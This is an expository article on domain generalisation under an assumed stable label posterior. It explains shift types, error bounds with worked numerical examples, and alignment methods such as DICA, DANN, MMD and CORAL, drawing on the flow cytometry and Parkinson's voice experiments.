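# Aligning input distributions for domain generalisation when the label posterior is assumed stable

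## What are the domains, and what is assumed to be the same in all of them?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. The sources may be patients, hospitals, cameras or picture styles. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training data and future data follow the same distribution, and accuracy can fall sharply when they do not. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier recognised people with 99.6% accuracy within its own image collection but only 11.8% on a different collection.

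### The blood-cell problem

The problem came from clinical laboratory work. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) looked at flow cytometry, a technique that records physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. A pathologist looking for leukaemia needs to examine the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, without other cells that would interfere with the analysis. An expert therefore first separates them by hand in a process called gating, plotting the cells two measurements at a time and drawing lines or polygons to exclude the unwanted ones.

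Laboratories handle dozens of cases a day and keep the gated samples of earlier patients. A classifier trained on those samples could gate the next patient's sample automatically if patients were alike, but biological and technical variation moves the whole cloud of points from one patient to the next. Among the 35 healthy patients in the experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, the proportion of cells that were lymphocytes ranged from 10 to 40%. The task is possible because some regularities hold across patients, such as the tendency of lymphocytes to score low on a measurement called side-scatter and high on one called CD45. Two years later, *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) took up the same application and, according to Zhou and colleagues, coined the term "domain generalisation".

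A domain is a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Both groups model each patient this way, and the definition is still used. In their case, X is the list of measurements for one cell, and Y records whether the cell is a lymphocyte. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, use the term "task" and note that "domain" and "environment" are also common. The learner gets labelled samples from several training domains and must predict labels in an unseen domain, whose joint distribution differs from those of the training domains.

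The new patient is connected to the old ones by the further assumption that every patient, past or future, is an independent draw from one population. Formally, each domain is a random draw from a distribution over distributions. This is easy to accept for patients but harder to picture for a benchmark such as PACS, whose four image styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) were not drawn at random. PACS contains 9,991 images, and the usual test is to train on three styles and predict on the fourth.

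Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, because the learner has unlabelled data from the target domain during training. In the laboratory, this would mean refitting the classifier for each patient using that patient's unlabelled cells. Muandet and colleagues object that refitting takes time, which is scarce in medical diagnosis. Domain generalisation allows only one round of training.

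The original method of Blanchard and colleagues is close to domain adaptation. It trains only on earlier patients, but at prediction time the classifier takes both the cell and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so it can classify the same measurements differently in different patients. Most later work dropped the sample as an input, as *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes, and looked for one rule from X to Y that would work in every domain.

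### Two factorisations of one distribution

Zhu and colleagues treat the domain itself as a random variable, which makes it possible to write down everything at once. By the chain rule of probability,

P(X, Y, D) = P(D) · P(X|D) · P(Y|X, D).

For the blood cells, P(D) is the probability of drawing a particular patient. P(X|D), the input marginal, is the distribution of that patient's cell measurements, ignoring the labels. P(Y|X, D), the posterior, is the probability that a cell from that patient with given measurements is a lymphocyte.

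The same joint distribution also splits the other way round:

P(X, Y, D) = P(D) · P(Y|D) · P(X|Y, D).

P(Y|D) gives the class proportions, for example 10% lymphocytes in one patient and 40% in another. P(X|Y, D) is the class-conditional distribution, which describes what a patient's lymphocytes look like and, separately, what the patient's other cells look like.

Neither equation assumes anything. Both hold for any patients whatever. An assumption enters only when someone declares that one of the factors does not depend on D, and such a declaration has consequences on the other side, because Bayes' rule ties the factors together:

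P(Y|X, D) = P(X|Y, D) · P(Y|D) / P(X|D).

The posterior, in other words, has the class proportions inside it.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Researchers have used the names for changes in these factors inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected published definitions of "covariate shift". P(Y|X) stays the same under some of them and changes under one. The usage has since mostly settled as follows.

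Under covariate shift, the input marginal P(X|D) changes between domains while the posterior P(Y|X, D) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but a picture of a cat is labelled "cat" in both domains.

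Label shift is a change in the class proportions P(Y|D). In the strict sense, it also requires the class-conditional distribution P(X|Y, D) to stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor for chest X-rays. In its training data, which run up to August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months but is much more common in January. The posterior changes too. If the only input were a cough, it would be much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in summer. But as the textbook chapter points out, the class proportions can change without changing the posterior where the input determines the label with certainty.

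Concept shift is a change in the posterior itself. The textbook's example is the soft drink, which goes by different names in different parts of the United States. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of the change from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction in the criteria for sepsis. After such a revision, the same patient record can carry a different label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when the input distribution stays the same (or, if the label causes the input, when the class proportions stay the same). Zhu and colleagues use the term "posterior drift" and drop that condition. Their typical case is a sentence that one annotator finds offensive and another does not.

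Several factors can change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside in 2012, judging them rarer than pure shifts and, as far as anyone then knew, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues now argue that in healthcare combined shifts are more common than not. In their invented example, a sepsis model loses accuracy when it moves to a second hospital. Investigators see that the input distributions differ and apply a standard correction for covariate shift, but accuracy barely improves. The two hospitals' monitoring devices produce different readings for the same patient, so a given reading no longer indicates the same risk of sepsis. In general, unlabelled data can reveal that P(X|D) has changed, but they cannot establish that P(Y|X, D) has stayed the same.

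### The stable-posterior assumption

Many methods rely on the assumption that P(Y|X, D) = P(Y|X), meaning that the distribution of the label given the input is the same in every domain. Under this assumption, the domains differ only in how their inputs are distributed. The argument for these methods is that matching the input distributions across the training domains is therefore enough for the model to work in an unseen domain.

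The label posterior is assumed to be stable given the raw input X, but in practice methods rarely match the distribution of X itself. Instead, the model computes a representation Z = g(X), the features its classifier uses, and training adjusts g until P(Z|D) is similar in all training domains. In an image classifier, g might be the whole network except its last layer. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, trace this approach to domain adaptation theory, where the raw input distributions cannot be controlled but a learned g can bring the domains closer together.

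Researchers do assume that P(Y|X, D) = P(Y|X). Zhou and colleagues say the field commonly assumes that only the marginal shifts while the posterior remains "relatively stable". They trace this assumption to the 2013 paper and give it as the reason so many methods align marginals. Wang and colleagues report a line of theory that assumes covariate shift outright, with one labelling function for all domains.

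Muandet and colleagues (2013) assume that the posterior "is stable or varies smoothly with the marginal", which covers two different assumptions. If the posterior is stable, one rule suits every patient. If it varies smoothly with the marginal, patients whose cells are distributed similarly have similar rules, but others may need different ones. In that case the marginal helps identify the right rule, and a method that makes all the marginals identical discards that information.

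For the blood cells, the paper gives reasons to assume both a stable posterior and one that varies smoothly. Its introduction argues that a cell's type is a stable function of its chemical attributes. Its conclusion defends the assumption by arguing that patients vary so much that no expert could apply the same gating to all of them, which supports smooth variation rather than a single rule. Blanchard and colleagues had already allowed both the marginal and the posterior to differ between patients. They observed that the expert, who gates by looking at the unlabelled cloud of points, in effect treats the posterior as a function of the marginal.

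The experiment by Muandet and colleagues does little to settle whether the posterior is stable across patients. With 10 patients for training and 25 for testing, the classifier that could adjust to each patient mislabelled 2.29% of the test cells, against 2.32% for a single classifier fitted to the merged data. A nearly stable posterior would produce a gap that small, but so might the small training set, if ten patients are too few to learn how the labelling rule varies. They wrote that the assumption of a stable posterior fails in many applications, where the posteriors differ substantially, and that how to generalise in those cases remained unclear.

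The assumption is easier to satisfy in computer vision, partly because of how researchers choose their test data. Zhu and colleagues observe that a single classifier does well in every domain of the standard image benchmarks. (This is a weaker condition than a stable posterior. If an ambiguous picture is a dog with probability 0.6 in one domain and 0.9 in another, the posteriors differ, but the best guess is "dog" in both.) New benchmarks continue this practice deliberately. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a collection of first-person video from different places, is designed to have large differences in the inputs while limiting concept shift. Its class proportions still differ from place to place, so it also contains label shift.

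*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) describes the field differently. It says most earlier work assumes that the class-conditional distribution P(X|Y, D) varies while the class proportions P(Y|D) stay fixed. This assumption concerns the other factorisation and does not in general imply a stable posterior. Both assumptions can hold, however, as in a collection of photographs and cartoons where each style is half cats and half dogs and no image is ambiguous. The class proportions are the same in both styles, each class looks different in each style, and a picture's label does not depend on its domain. Image benchmarks are close enough to this example that both descriptions of the field can seem right.

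The definition of a shared posterior has a gap when the domains are photographs and cartoons. It requires the same input to have the same label probabilities in both domains, but hardly any picture could belong to both. P(Y|X, D) is determined only on a domain's support, the set of inputs that can occur in it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when the supports do not match, the usual measure of concept shift, an average difference between the two posteriors, can take arbitrary values. If two training domains have no inputs in common, some single P(Y|X) always fits both perfectly, so no data from them could contradict the stable-posterior assumption.

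Chen and Xia propose to compare neighbours instead. Their method pairs inputs from one domain with inputs from the other so that the average distance within pairs is small, with an added penalty term that makes the pairing unique. It then measures how far apart the label distributions are within each pair and averages the result:

concept shift = average over pairs (x, x′) of the distance between P(Y|X = x, D = 1) and P(Y|X = x′, D = 2).

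This quantity is well defined even when the supports are disjoint, and it can be estimated from labelled samples. But it differs slightly from the original notion, because two domains that share a labelling rule can still show a positive concept shift if some pairs straddle the boundary between classes. Its value also depends on how nearness is measured. The comparison doesn't mean much unless a photograph of a cat and a cartoon of a cat are neighbours, and by pixel distance they may well not be.

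## Why is aligning the input distributions enough if the posterior is stable?

If the posterior is stable, the domain's own input marginal and a factor common to all domains together make up its joint distribution:

P(x, y|d) = P(x|d) · P(y|x).

The joint distribution is the product of the input marginal and the label posterior. If the posterior is stable, two domains with the same input marginal therefore have the same joint distribution, so any rule has the same error in both. Conversely, domains with the same joint distribution always have the same input marginal, because summing the joint distribution over the labels gives the marginal.

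### When the marginals are close but not equal

Real domains seldom match exactly, so it is useful to know how much a mismatch can cost. Take any rule f that assigns one label to each input, and let r(x) be the probability that f is wrong on input x:

r(x) = 1 − P(Y = f(x) | X = x).

This number depends on the rule and on the posterior, and neither of them changes from one domain to another. The error of f in domain d is the average of r(x) over the inputs of that domain:

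error of f in d = Σₓ P(x|d) · r(x).

Subtracting the error in domain 2 from the error in domain 1 gives

gap = Σₓ [P(x|1) − P(x|2)] · r(x).

Some of the brackets are positive and some are negative, while r(x) always lies between 0 and 1. The gap would be largest if f were always wrong on the inputs that are more common in domain 1 and always right on the rest. It therefore cannot exceed the sum of the positive brackets. That sum is the total variation distance between the two marginals, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical marginals and 1 for marginals with no inputs in common. The same bound holds with the domains swapped, so

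|error in domain 1 − error in domain 2| ≤ total variation distance between P(X|1) and P(X|2).

*Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, covers the special case where the input determines the label with certainty. In that case, f is wrong on some region of inputs and right everywhere else, and the gap is exactly the difference in that region's probability between the two domains. Total variation is the largest such difference over all regions, so it can greatly overstate the gap for a particular rule.

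### An example with two inputs

Suppose only two inputs, a and b, can occur. In every domain, P(Y=1|a) = 0.9 and P(Y=1|b) = 0.2. Input a has probability 0.8 in domain 1 and 0.3 in domain 2. Multiplying each domain's input distribution by the shared posterior gives the first two columns of figures below.

| Input and label | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Either domain, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, label 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
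| a, label 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| b, label 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| b, label 0 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The rule "1 on a, 0 on b" is wrong in the two middle rows. Its error is 0.08 + 0.04 = 12% in domain 1 and 0.03 + 0.14 = 17% in domain 2. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points, but the actual gap is 5. The gap is small because the rule is almost as reliable on b (wrong 20% of the time) as on a (wrong 10% of the time), so changing how common each input is has little effect on the error. The rule "always 1" is wrong on b 80% of the time, and its error rises from 24% in domain 1 to 59% in domain 2.

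We can now reweight both domains so that a and b each have probability 0.5. In domain 1, every example of a is weighted by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every example of b by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In domain 2, the weights are about 1.67 and 0.71. Each example keeps its label, so the posterior does not change. The two joint distributions become identical, as the last column shows, and the rule "1 on a, 0 on b" errs 15% of the time in both reweighted domains. In the original domains, it still errs 12% and 17% of the time.

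If the posterior is stable, aligning the inputs also equalises the class proportions. Here, label 1 makes up 76% of domain 1 and 41% of domain 2 before alignment, and 55% of both afterwards. The proof therefore does not need equal proportions at the start. Tan, Yang and Huang, in *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective*, describe the usual approach as presuming a stable posterior on the basis that class proportions are the same in every domain.

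Reweighting would fail in the example if b never occurred in domain 1, because there would be no examples of b to weight. Johansson, Ranganath and Sontag make this point in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), and add that weighted estimates have high variance even where the method applies. In the example, a fifth of the data from domain 1 makes up half of the reweighted population.

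A pair of examples in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how much depends on the stable posterior. In a version with round numbers, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The learner can use only threshold rules, which assign label 1 below a cut-off and label 0 above it. The best cut-off on the training data is 0.7, which assigns label 0 to every target input.

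If the posterior is stable, every target label is 1 and this rule is always wrong. Reweighting the training data towards the target inputs moves the cut-off to 1 and reduces the target error to zero. But if the target labels are all 0 instead, the original rule is always right, and reweighting makes it always wrong. The training data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether reweighting will help.

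### The role of P(D)

The full factorisation from the previous section also contains P(D), the probability of drawing each domain. With a stable posterior it reads

P(X, Y, D) = P(D) · P(X|D) · P(Y|X).

P(D) only determines how much weight each domain gets in the average error. In the example, the rule "1 on a, 0 on b" has an error of 12% in domain 1 and 17% in domain 2, whatever P(D) is. Its average error is 14.5% if the two domains are equally likely and 12.5% if 90% of the data come from domain 1.

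Alignment makes X independent of D, so P(D) · P(X|D) becomes P(D) · P(X), and the whole distribution becomes P(D) · P(X) · P(Y|X). Knowing the domain then gives no information about the input or the label. In the reweighted example, the error is 15% in both domains, so the average error is 15% for any choice of P(D).

Mutual information is a standard way to express the same condition. It measures how much one variable reveals about another, and for inputs and domains it equals

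I(X; D) = Σ_d P(d) · KL(P(X|d) ‖ P(X)),

where P(X) is the marginal of the merged data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every domain that can occur has the same input marginal. Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*, state this equivalence for learned representations, and it holds for raw inputs for the same reason.

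Tan and colleagues use a measure with the same form, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare the domains' joint distributions of features and labels. They weight all domains equally. The weights affect the size of the measured mismatch. In the two-input example, I(X; D) is about 0.19 bits when the domains are equally likely and about 0.07 bits when 90% of the data come from domain 1, although each domain's marginal is the same in both cases. A rare domain can differ greatly from the others and still add little to the total. But as long as every weight is positive, the total is zero only if the domains' marginals match.

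### A bound that does not assume a stable posterior

Domain adaptation theorists started without assuming a stable posterior and asked what else can change the error. They consider a source domain, which supplies the labelled training data, and a target domain, where the rule will be used. Each domain has a labelling function, f_S or f_T, that gives the probability that an input has label 1. For a rule h that outputs 0 or 1, the error in a domain is, as before, the average of r(x) = |h(x) − f(x)| over that domain's inputs.

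Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin with a bound of this form:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the input marginals + disagreement between the labelling functions.

The disagreement is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, taken over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever is smaller.

The proof turns the target error into the source error in two steps and bounds the change at each step. The target error is the average of |h(x) − f_T(x)| over target inputs. The first step averages the same quantity over source inputs instead. By the earlier argument, this changes the result by at most the total variation distance. The second step replaces f_T with f_S, which gives the source error and changes the result by at most the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over source inputs. Reversing the steps gives the version of the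 bound in which |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| is averaged over target inputs.

Ben-David and colleagues measured the distance as twice the total variation, but Tian (2024) derives the bound in lecture slides without the factor of two. In the two-input example, Tian's version bounds the target error of the rule "1 on a, 0 on b" at 12% + 50% = 62%. With the doubled distance, the bound is 112%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

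Ben-David and colleagues expected the disagreement to be small in practice, and they focused on the distance. Total variation doesn't suit their purpose well because it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences on sets of inputs that are irrelevant to the mistakes a given learner could make.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, keep the same three terms but use a narrower distance. Let H be the set of rules available to the learner, including rules that return a probability. For any two rules in H and any threshold t between 0 and 1, collect the inputs on which the two rules differ by more than t. The distance is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set formed in this way. Their Theorem 4.1 is

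ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(P_S(X), P_T(X)) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| },

where ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, d is the narrower distance, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs.

If the posterior is stable, f_S(x) = f_T(x) for every x, so the disagreement is zero, leaving only the source error and the distance. If the marginals also match, the distance is zero and the target error is no larger than the source error. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that, under covariate shift, matching the marginals and achieving a small source error is sufficient. They add that without a stable posterior, the labelling functions must also be close.

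### Which distance has to be small

Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any set of rules H, but their proof works only if H contains the labelling functions, because it uses the distance to compare h with them. Suppose H contains just the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1". Any two rules chosen from H, including the same rule twice, agree everywhere or differ everywhere, so the distance between any two domains is zero. In the two-input example the disagreement is also zero, so the theorem would imply that the target error of "always 1" is at most its source error of 24%, but its target error is 59%. Adding the labelling function to H raises the distance to 0.5 and gives a valid bound of 74%.

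Ben-David, Luu and colleagues had already shown that the choice of distance matters even when the posterior is stable. They number equally spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points are source inputs, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are target inputs, all with label 1. No point occurs in both domains, so a single posterior fits both. The learner again uses threshold rules, and any two threshold rules differ on an interval. Since odd and even points alternate, any interval contains almost the same share of each. With six points in each domain, the shares differ by at most 1/6, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

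By this measure the domains are nearly aligned, yet the rule "always 0" has no error on the source and 100% error on the target. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, which correctly indicates the danger. The paper also proves that for any learner given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there are domains with a stable posterior and an arbitrarily small interval distance on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more.

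The choice of distance matters only when the marginals are approximately aligned, because every distance between equal marginals is zero. Approximate alignment guarantees little unless the distance is sensitive to the sets of inputs on which the rule can be wrong.

As described in the previous section, the disagreement term is arbitrary when the supports differ. For the odd and even points, it is 0 if one function labels all the points in both domains, and 1 if f_S is 0 everywhere and f_T is 1 everywhere. Both choices fit the data. Chen and Xia conclude that the bound of Zhao and colleagues is loose in this situation and impossible to estimate from data. Identical marginals avoid this problem because their supports are also identical. Chen and Xia's own measure, which compares neighbouring inputs, then equals the ordinary disagreement if the labels are deterministic and the added penalty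 is zero.

### The older bound with a joint error

Much of the work on aligning representations relies on another bound from the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, which they had published in an earlier form in 2006. Leaving out the allowance for finite samples, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The distance d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between source and target in the probability that two rules in H disagree. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both domains, and a learner with labels only from the source is unlikely to find a good rule for the target.

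The proof compares h with the rule that achieves λ. That rule belongs to H by definition, so the narrow distance is enough and the labelling functions may lie outside H. With the constant rules, for instance, λ is 0.24 + 0.59 = 0.83, so the bound on the target error of "always 1" is 107%, which is valid but uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues chose this approach partly because it needed only some rule that was good enough for both domains, so they did not have to assume that the labelling rule was the same in both.

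When the posterior is stable, the joint error λ makes the bound looser than necessary. In the two-input example, with all four possible rules available, the best joint rule is "1 on a, 0 on b", and λ is 12% + 17% = 29%. The bound on this rule's target error is 12% + 50% + 29% = 91%. After reweighting, the domains are identical, so the distance is zero, but λ is 15% + 15% = 30%. The bound is then 45%, three times the actual error. All of λ here comes from label noise, because the labelling function is the same in both domains.

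The version with the disagreement term gives exactly 15% after reweighting. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the same substitution in its own bound, because the first bound of Ben-David and colleagues eliminates the joint error when the labelling functions are equal. Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason to prefer the disagreement term. It describes the two domains themselves, while λ depends on the choice of H and is usually intractable to compute. If the labels contain no noise and H includes the shared labelling function, λ is zero and the two approaches agree.

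### What "enough" means

The proof shows that error carries over between aligned domains, not that the error is low. In the reweighted example, "always 1" errs 45% of the time in both domains, and no rule can get below 15%, because the labels are noisy. This minimum depends on the common marginal. The rule "1 on a, 0 on b" has an error of 11% if both domains are aligned to P(a) = 0.9, and 19% if they are aligned to P(a) = 0.1.

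The errors can also match without alignment. If P(Y=1|b) were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same rule would be wrong 10% of the time on each input, and so in every domain, however common a and b were. The most probable label for each input is the same in both domains even before any reweighting.

The aligned variable must be the one whose posterior is stable. The algebra works for both raw inputs X and a representation Z = g(X), and Chen and Xia treat the two alike. But replacing X with Z also changes the proof's premise to P(Y|Z, D) = P(Y|Z), which Nguyen and colleagues list as a separate condition. Neither matching the distributions of Z nor a stable P(Y|X, D) guarantees it.

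## How do methods align the training domains, and what does that promise for an unseen one?

Most alignment methods learn the representation Z = g(X), together with a classifier that works on it, by minimising a sum of two terms:

prediction loss on the training domains + w · distance between P(Z|D=1), …, P(Z|D=N).

N is the number of training domains, and the weight w controls how much accuracy the method may give up for better alignment. With w = 0, the method is pooled training. Minimising the distance alone would be useless, because a g that sends every input to the same point aligns the domains perfectly but keeps no information about the labels.

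### DICA

The 2013 paper by Muandet and colleagues proposed one of the first such methods, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. DICA represents each domain by its kernel mean embedding, a function whose value at x is the average similarity between x and the domain's inputs:

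μ_d(x) = average of k(x, X) over inputs X from domain d.

For a patient's blood cells, this function resembles a smoothed histogram that is high where the patient has many cells. With a Gaussian kernel, two domains have the same embedding only if they have the same input marginal, so the embedding loses no information about that marginal.

The distributional variance measures how far the embeddings lie from their average μ̄:

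V = (1/N) Σ_d ‖μ_d − μ̄‖².

V is the average similarity of two inputs from the same domain, minus the average similarity of two inputs whose domains are picked independently at random. It is zero exactly when all N marginals are equal.

DICA builds each new feature as a weighted sum of similarities to the n training inputs:

z(x) = β₁k(x₁, x) + … + β_n k(x_n, x).

The weights for m features form a matrix B with n rows and m columns. The same formula applies to a cell from a new patient.

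To stop the features from becoming uninformative, DICA also requires Y to be independent of X given Z. Someone who knew a cell's features would then learn nothing more about its type from the raw measurements. If this independence held exactly, P(Y|X) would depend on X only through Z, so a posterior that was stable in X would also be stable in Z.

Muandet and colleagues pursue this requirement indirectly, through inverse regression, which estimates how the average input changes with the label. Under a linearity condition, the differences between the class averages, corrected for the covariance of the inputs, give the directions of features that carry information about the label. Two labels give only one such difference, so the procedure finds one informative feature, although the kernel lets that feature be a complicated function of the measurements.

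Both requirements enter a single ratio, and DICA chooses the B that maximises it:

(1/n) tr(Bᵀ L(L + nεI)⁻¹ K² B) / tr(BᵀKQKB + BᵀKB).

K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs. L is the corresponding table for labels, with 1 for pairs that share a label and 0 otherwise. The trace, tr, sums a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. The numerator is large when the features separate the class averages. In the denominator, Q gives positive weight to pairs from the same domain and negative weight to pairs from different domains, which makes tr(BᵀKQKB) the distributional variance of the new features. The term tr(BᵀKB) penalises large transformations.

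Multiplying B by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so we can fix the denominator and maximise the numerator. Setting the derivative to zero gives a generalised eigenvalue problem:

(1/n) L(L + nεI)⁻¹ K² B = (KQK + K) B Γ.

Γ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Each column of B is an eigenvector that defines one feature, and its eigenvalue is the ratio for that feature alone. DICA keeps the m columns with the largest eigenvalues. The solution balances the two requirements and generally meets neither exactly.

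### Blood cells and voice recordings

Muandet and colleagues tested DICA on blood samples from 30 transplant patients, not the 35 healthy patients studied by Blanchard and colleagues. The task was to find a type of immune cell associated with graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the recipient's body. These cells made up 10 to 30% of each sample.

In the main comparison, they trained on 29 patients and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every patient. They used two versions of a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. The pooled version merged the training patients. The distributional version followed Blanchard and colleagues in also using the new patient's unlabelled cells, and gave more influence to training patients whose samples resembled those cells. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent, with the spread across patients.

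| Features | Pooled classifier | Distributional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 92.03 ± 8.21 | 93.19 ± 7.20 |
| Inverse regression without alignment | 92.40 ± 8.63 | 92.92 ± 8.20 |
| DICA | 92.72 ± 6.41 | 94.80 ± 3.81 |

For the pooled classifier, DICA gained 0.69 percentage points over the raw measurements. About half of that gain came from inverse regression, which ignores the domains, leaving 0.32 points for alignment. These differences are much smaller than the spread across patients. They could still reflect a real effect, because every method was tested on the same patients, but the paper reports no paired test.

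The distributional classifier improved more, from 93.19% to 94.80%. Complete alignment would have removed the differences between patients that this classifier uses, so the result fits a labelling rule that varies with the marginal better than it fits a stable posterior with full alignment.

DICA also needed enough data to help. In a second comparison, with 10 training patients and 20 test patients, the pooled classifier scored 91.37% with DICA and 91.68% without it when each patient contributed 100 cells. With 1,000 cells per patient, it scored 94.16% with DICA and 93.57% without it.

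In the other experiment, Muandet and colleagues predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 16 voice measurements, training on 30 of the 42 patients. For the pooled model, DICA reduced the typical error on the motor score from 9.58 to 8.40 points. Kernel principal component analysis, which compresses the inputs without using labels or domains, reduced it almost as much, to 8.54. Muandet and colleagues report that DICA consistently did better than the alternatives, but not by a statistically significant margin.

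### Training against a domain classifier

Muandet and colleagues suggested adding the distributional variance to a classifier's training objective, so that the features and the classifier could be learned together. This approach became standard with neural networks, where various distances replaced the variance.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, measured the distance with a second classifier. Their network, known as DANN, has a feature extractor g, a label classifier and a domain classifier that tries to tell from the features which domain an input came from. If even a good domain classifier does no better than guessing, the feature distributions must be similar. The objective is

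E = label loss − w · domain loss.

The feature extractor and the label classifier minimise E. The domain classifier maximises it, which means minimising its own loss. In each training step, the parameters θ of the feature extractor change according to

θ ← θ − η (∂ label loss/∂θ − w · ∂ domain loss/∂θ),

where η is the step size. The minus sign before w pushes the features towards whatever makes the domain classifier worse.

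A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier lets ordinary training software train the two against each other. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. The domain classifier receives its normal gradient and learns to tell the domains apart, while the feature extractor receives the reversed gradient and learns features that make the domains harder to distinguish.

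Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation, where one of the two domains is the target's unlabelled inputs. In one demonstration, the source was two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified them all correctly. For domain generalisation, the domain classifier has to distinguish the training domains from one another. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes a version with a single classifier that chooses among all the training domains. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) uses one classifier per domain to separate that domain from the rest, so the number of classifiers grows with the number of domains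 rather than the number of pairs.

DANN's distance is closely related to mutual information. With the usual logarithmic loss, the lowest average loss any domain classifier can reach is H(D) − I(Z; D), where H(D) is the uncertainty about the domain before seeing the features and I(Z; D) is the mutual information between the features and the domain. Raising this minimum lowers I(Z; D), which is zero exactly when the feature distributions match. A real domain classifier may not reach the minimum, and its higher loss then makes the domains look better aligned than they are. Ganin and colleagues therefore require the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier, to preserve the guarantee from the theory of Ben-David and colleagues.

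### MMD, CORAL and what each distance can miss

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ between the kernel mean embeddings of two distributions. For two domains, DICA's distributional variance is a quarter of the squared MMD. The squared MMD, averaged over pairs of training domains, can also serve as the penalty when training a network, with no need for a second classifier.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices of two training domains, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty is proportional to the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. Some implementations also penalise differences in the feature means.

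A small example shows how these distances can differ. Suppose Z is a single number. In domain 1, it is −1 or 1, each with probability 1/2. In domain 2, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The domains share no feature values, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. But both domains have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| CORAL, with or without the means | 0 |
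| Logistic regression as domain classifier | assigns probability 1/2 to each domain |
| Flexible domain classifier | separates the domains perfectly |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.15 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | less than 0.0000001 |

CORAL detects no difference between the domains because it compares only variances and covariances. Logistic regression also detects none, because when two equally large domains have the same mean features, its loss is lowest when it gives the features zero weight. The simplest version of DANN shares this limitation because its domain classifier is a logistic regression. A Gaussian MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but if the kernel is much wider than the data, the MMD becomes so small that sampling noise would hide it.

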